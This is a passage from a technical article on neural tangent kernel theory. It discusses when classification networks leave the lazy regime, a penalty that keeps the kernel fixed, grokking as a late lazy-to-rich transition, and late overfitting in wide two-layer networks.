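Take one example with label 1 and start at f = 0 and λ = 1. While the kernel is nearly constant, f grows roughly as log t. The conservation law for λ² − 4f²/m still holds, because its derivation does not depend on the loss, so

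λ = √(1 + 4f²/m)

with fixed activation patterns. The kernel has grown by 41 per cent when f reaches √m/2, which takes until t ≈ exp(√m/2). At width 100 that is about 150, and at width 10,000 about 5 × 10²¹. Training is therefore lazy for an extremely long time in a wide network, but not for ever.

*Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems* (2025) proves that, for fully connected and residual networks trained with cross-entropy, the kernel on the training samples cannot stay uniformly close to its infinite-width limit over all time. The proof is by contradiction, and a simple version works for the one-example network. If that network's kernel stayed near 1, its output would grow without limit, and by the conservation law the kernel would have to grow too.

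This is also why Ji and Telgarsky's guarantee covers a limited number of steps. They fix a target loss ε, and their bound on the neurons' movement holds for 2B²/(ηε) steps, where B is the distance to their reference point and grows as log(1/ε). In the earlier example with n = 1,000, δ = 0.01 and margin 1/2, their formulas for ε = 0.01 and η = 1 give about two billion neurons and 1.6 million steps. Lowering ε to 10⁻⁶ raises these to 6.9 billion neurons and 53 billion steps. The number of guaranteed steps thus grows exponentially in √m, as it does in the one-example network.

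Whether a classifier counts as lazy depends on when training stops. According to *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification* (2020), training with an exponentially decaying loss eventually reaches the rich solution from any finite initial scale. But if training stops at a fixed loss, however small, a network with a large enough initial scale is still in the kernel regime. In the one-example network with m neurons, the kernel starts to change substantially at a loss of about exp(−√m/2). If training stops at a loss of 10⁻¹⁰, networks much wider than about 2,100 neurons are still lazy.

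### A penalty that keeps the kernel fixed

Weight decay pulls the weights towards zero, which destroys the lazy regime. A penalty on the distance from the initial weights has the opposite effect. Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues (2026), in *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification*, add b/2 times the squared distance between the weights and their starting values to the loss. They prove that for any fixed b > 0, the network and its linearisation, trained with the same penalty, differ by at most order

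(log m)^p/√m

at all times and for all inputs in a bounded region, with high probability over the initialisation. The exponent p depends only on the architecture. The theorem covers cross-entropy with ordinary labels, and more generally convex losses whose slope is bounded wherever the loss is no larger than at the start.

Gradient flow never increases the sum of loss and penalty, so the penalty never exceeds the initial loss L₀, and the weights stay within a distance √(2L₀/b) of their initial values, whatever the width. Inside a ball of fixed radius, the second derivatives of the output are at most of order (log m)^p/√m, so the gradients and the kernel hardly change.

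With one training example, b = 0.01 and λ = 1, the bound on how far the weights move is about 12. By direct calculation, they move about 3.4, and the output settles at 3.4, which corresponds to a probability of 0.97 for the correct class.

The proof requires a twice differentiable activation, so it does not cover the ReLU. At width 10,000, the earlier flip count suggests that a ReLU network in this example would lose about 0.007 of its kernel to flips and gain about 0.002 from the smooth terms. Both changes are small, and the loss shrinks as 1/√m, so a similar result for the ReLU seems likely.

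Plenk and colleagues also prove the 1/√m rate, up to logarithmic factors, without a penalty if the targets give every class a positive probability. Label smoothing produces such targets by replacing 0 and 1 with values slightly inside that range. The output that minimizes the loss is then finite, and the weights can stop changing.

In one experiment, a four-layer network was trained to separate odd from even MNIST digits, and the kernel was tracked at three inputs. With ordinary labels and no penalty, the kernel diverged. With label smoothing, it converged, but to a value noticeably different from the initial one. With the penalty set to b = 0.01, it stayed almost constant, even in fairly narrow networks.

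### Delayed generalisation

A late departure from the lazy regime can explain grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but begins to predict new data well only much later. Researchers first reported grokking in 2022 for small arithmetic tasks.

Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, proved that weight decay can cause such a transition and that it can be sharp. They multiply the initial weights by a large factor α and let c shrink as a power of α. For classification with an exponential loss, the network behaves like a kernel classifier until just before

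(1/c) log α

Slightly later, the network reaches a solution that satisfies the first-order conditions for the largest margin at a given weight norm. The relative gap between the two times becomes arbitrarily small as α grows. During the kernel phase, the weights shrink a great deal but their overall direction hardly changes, so fixed-kernel theory still applies after rescaling.

The estimate log(Y/|y|)/(2c) has the same form. Multiplying the weights by α multiplies Y by α², which delays the end of lazy training by (log α)/c.

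The theorem assumes that the network is smooth, which excludes the ReLU, that its initial output is zero, and that its output scales as a power of the weights. Lyu and colleagues also tested a two-layer ReLU network of width 1,024, trained with cross-entropy on 40 per cent of the addition table modulo 97. With weight decay c = 10⁻⁴ and a learning rate of 0.002, the network classified all training examples correctly within a million steps, while test accuracy stayed close to chance. Test accuracy jumped to 100 per cent after roughly ten times as many steps. This delay is consistent with the decay time 1/c, which is 5 million steps at this learning rate. Larger initial weights delayed the jump. Stronger decay brought it forward, but decay that was too strong prevented fitting. Without decay, the network still generalised eventually, but gradually.

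Grokking does not require weight decay. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, found it in two-layer networks trained with squared loss and plain gradient descent, while the norm of the weights increased. In their simplest case, the output weights are fixed, the activation is h + (κ/2)h², and the target is the square of the d-dimensional input's component along one direction. The initial kernel has eigenvalue 1/d on linear functions and 2κ/d² on quadratic ones, so a fixed kernel needs about d²/(2κ) examples to learn the target. A network whose hidden weights can turn towards that direction needs far fewer.

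Kumar and colleagues argue that grokking requires an initial kernel poorly aligned with the target, training that starts in the lazy regime, and enough examples for the network to generalise but too few for training and test loss to fall together. Increasing the output scale lengthened the delay between fitting the training data and generalising, and a small enough scale removed it. In the limit of large scale, the network never left the kernel solution and predicted badly.

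This is consistent with the kernel freezing under squared loss, because in that account the network fits the training set only imperfectly while it is lazy, and the remaining residual can then drive the slower change in features. Without weight decay, gradient flow would stop at the lazy solution if it fitted the data exactly. With weight decay, the weights can keep changing after an exact fit. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) describes a fast phase that ends near the lazy solution, followed by a slow drift towards the rich solution among the many weight settings that fit the data.

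Whether a late move to rich training helps depends on the task. Lyu and colleagues constructed cases of "misgrokking", in which the kernel solution generalises and the later one does not. In a diagonal linear network, they found grokking when the target depended on three input coordinates, but a sudden drop in test accuracy when a linear classifier could separate the data with a large L2 margin.

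### Late overfitting in large networks

Training can also start in the rich regime and end with the error of a fixed kernel. Montanari and Urbani (2025) found this for the mean-field scaling with noisy targets in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*. In their model, the hidden vectors keep length 1, and the target is a function of one direction of the input plus random noise. The number of examples n and the input dimension d are large, and the ratio n/(md) stays fixed as the width m grows.

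In Montanari and Urbani's analysis, gradient flow on the squared loss has separate time scales. By a time of order 1 in their units, the hidden weights have turned towards the relevant direction, and training and test error have fallen together. Between times 1 and m, the training error falls slowly and the test error stays roughly constant. From times of order m onwards, the network fits the noise. The training error goes to zero, the test error rises to that of a kernel method whose kernel does not depend on the data, and the hidden weights lose their alignment with the relevant direction. Montanari and Urbani call this feature unlearning.

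To fit noise of standard deviation τ, the output weights must have an average size of at least a constant times τ√m, so they have to grow from order 1 to order √m. With the output scale 1/m, weights of order √m are equivalent to weights of order 1 under the standard scaling 1/√m, which is lazy. The residual left by the noise drives this growth, and because each output weight grows slowly, overfitting starts later in wider networks.

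Most of these results come from equations in which Gaussian random functions replace the network's errors. Simulations of real two-layer networks with d = 200, trained by stochastic gradient descent, agreed well with the equations. Montanari and Urbani proved without the Gaussian approximation that, for bounded activations, the gap between training and test error stays small for times well below m^(1/4). The ReLU is unbounded, so this result does not apply to it directly.
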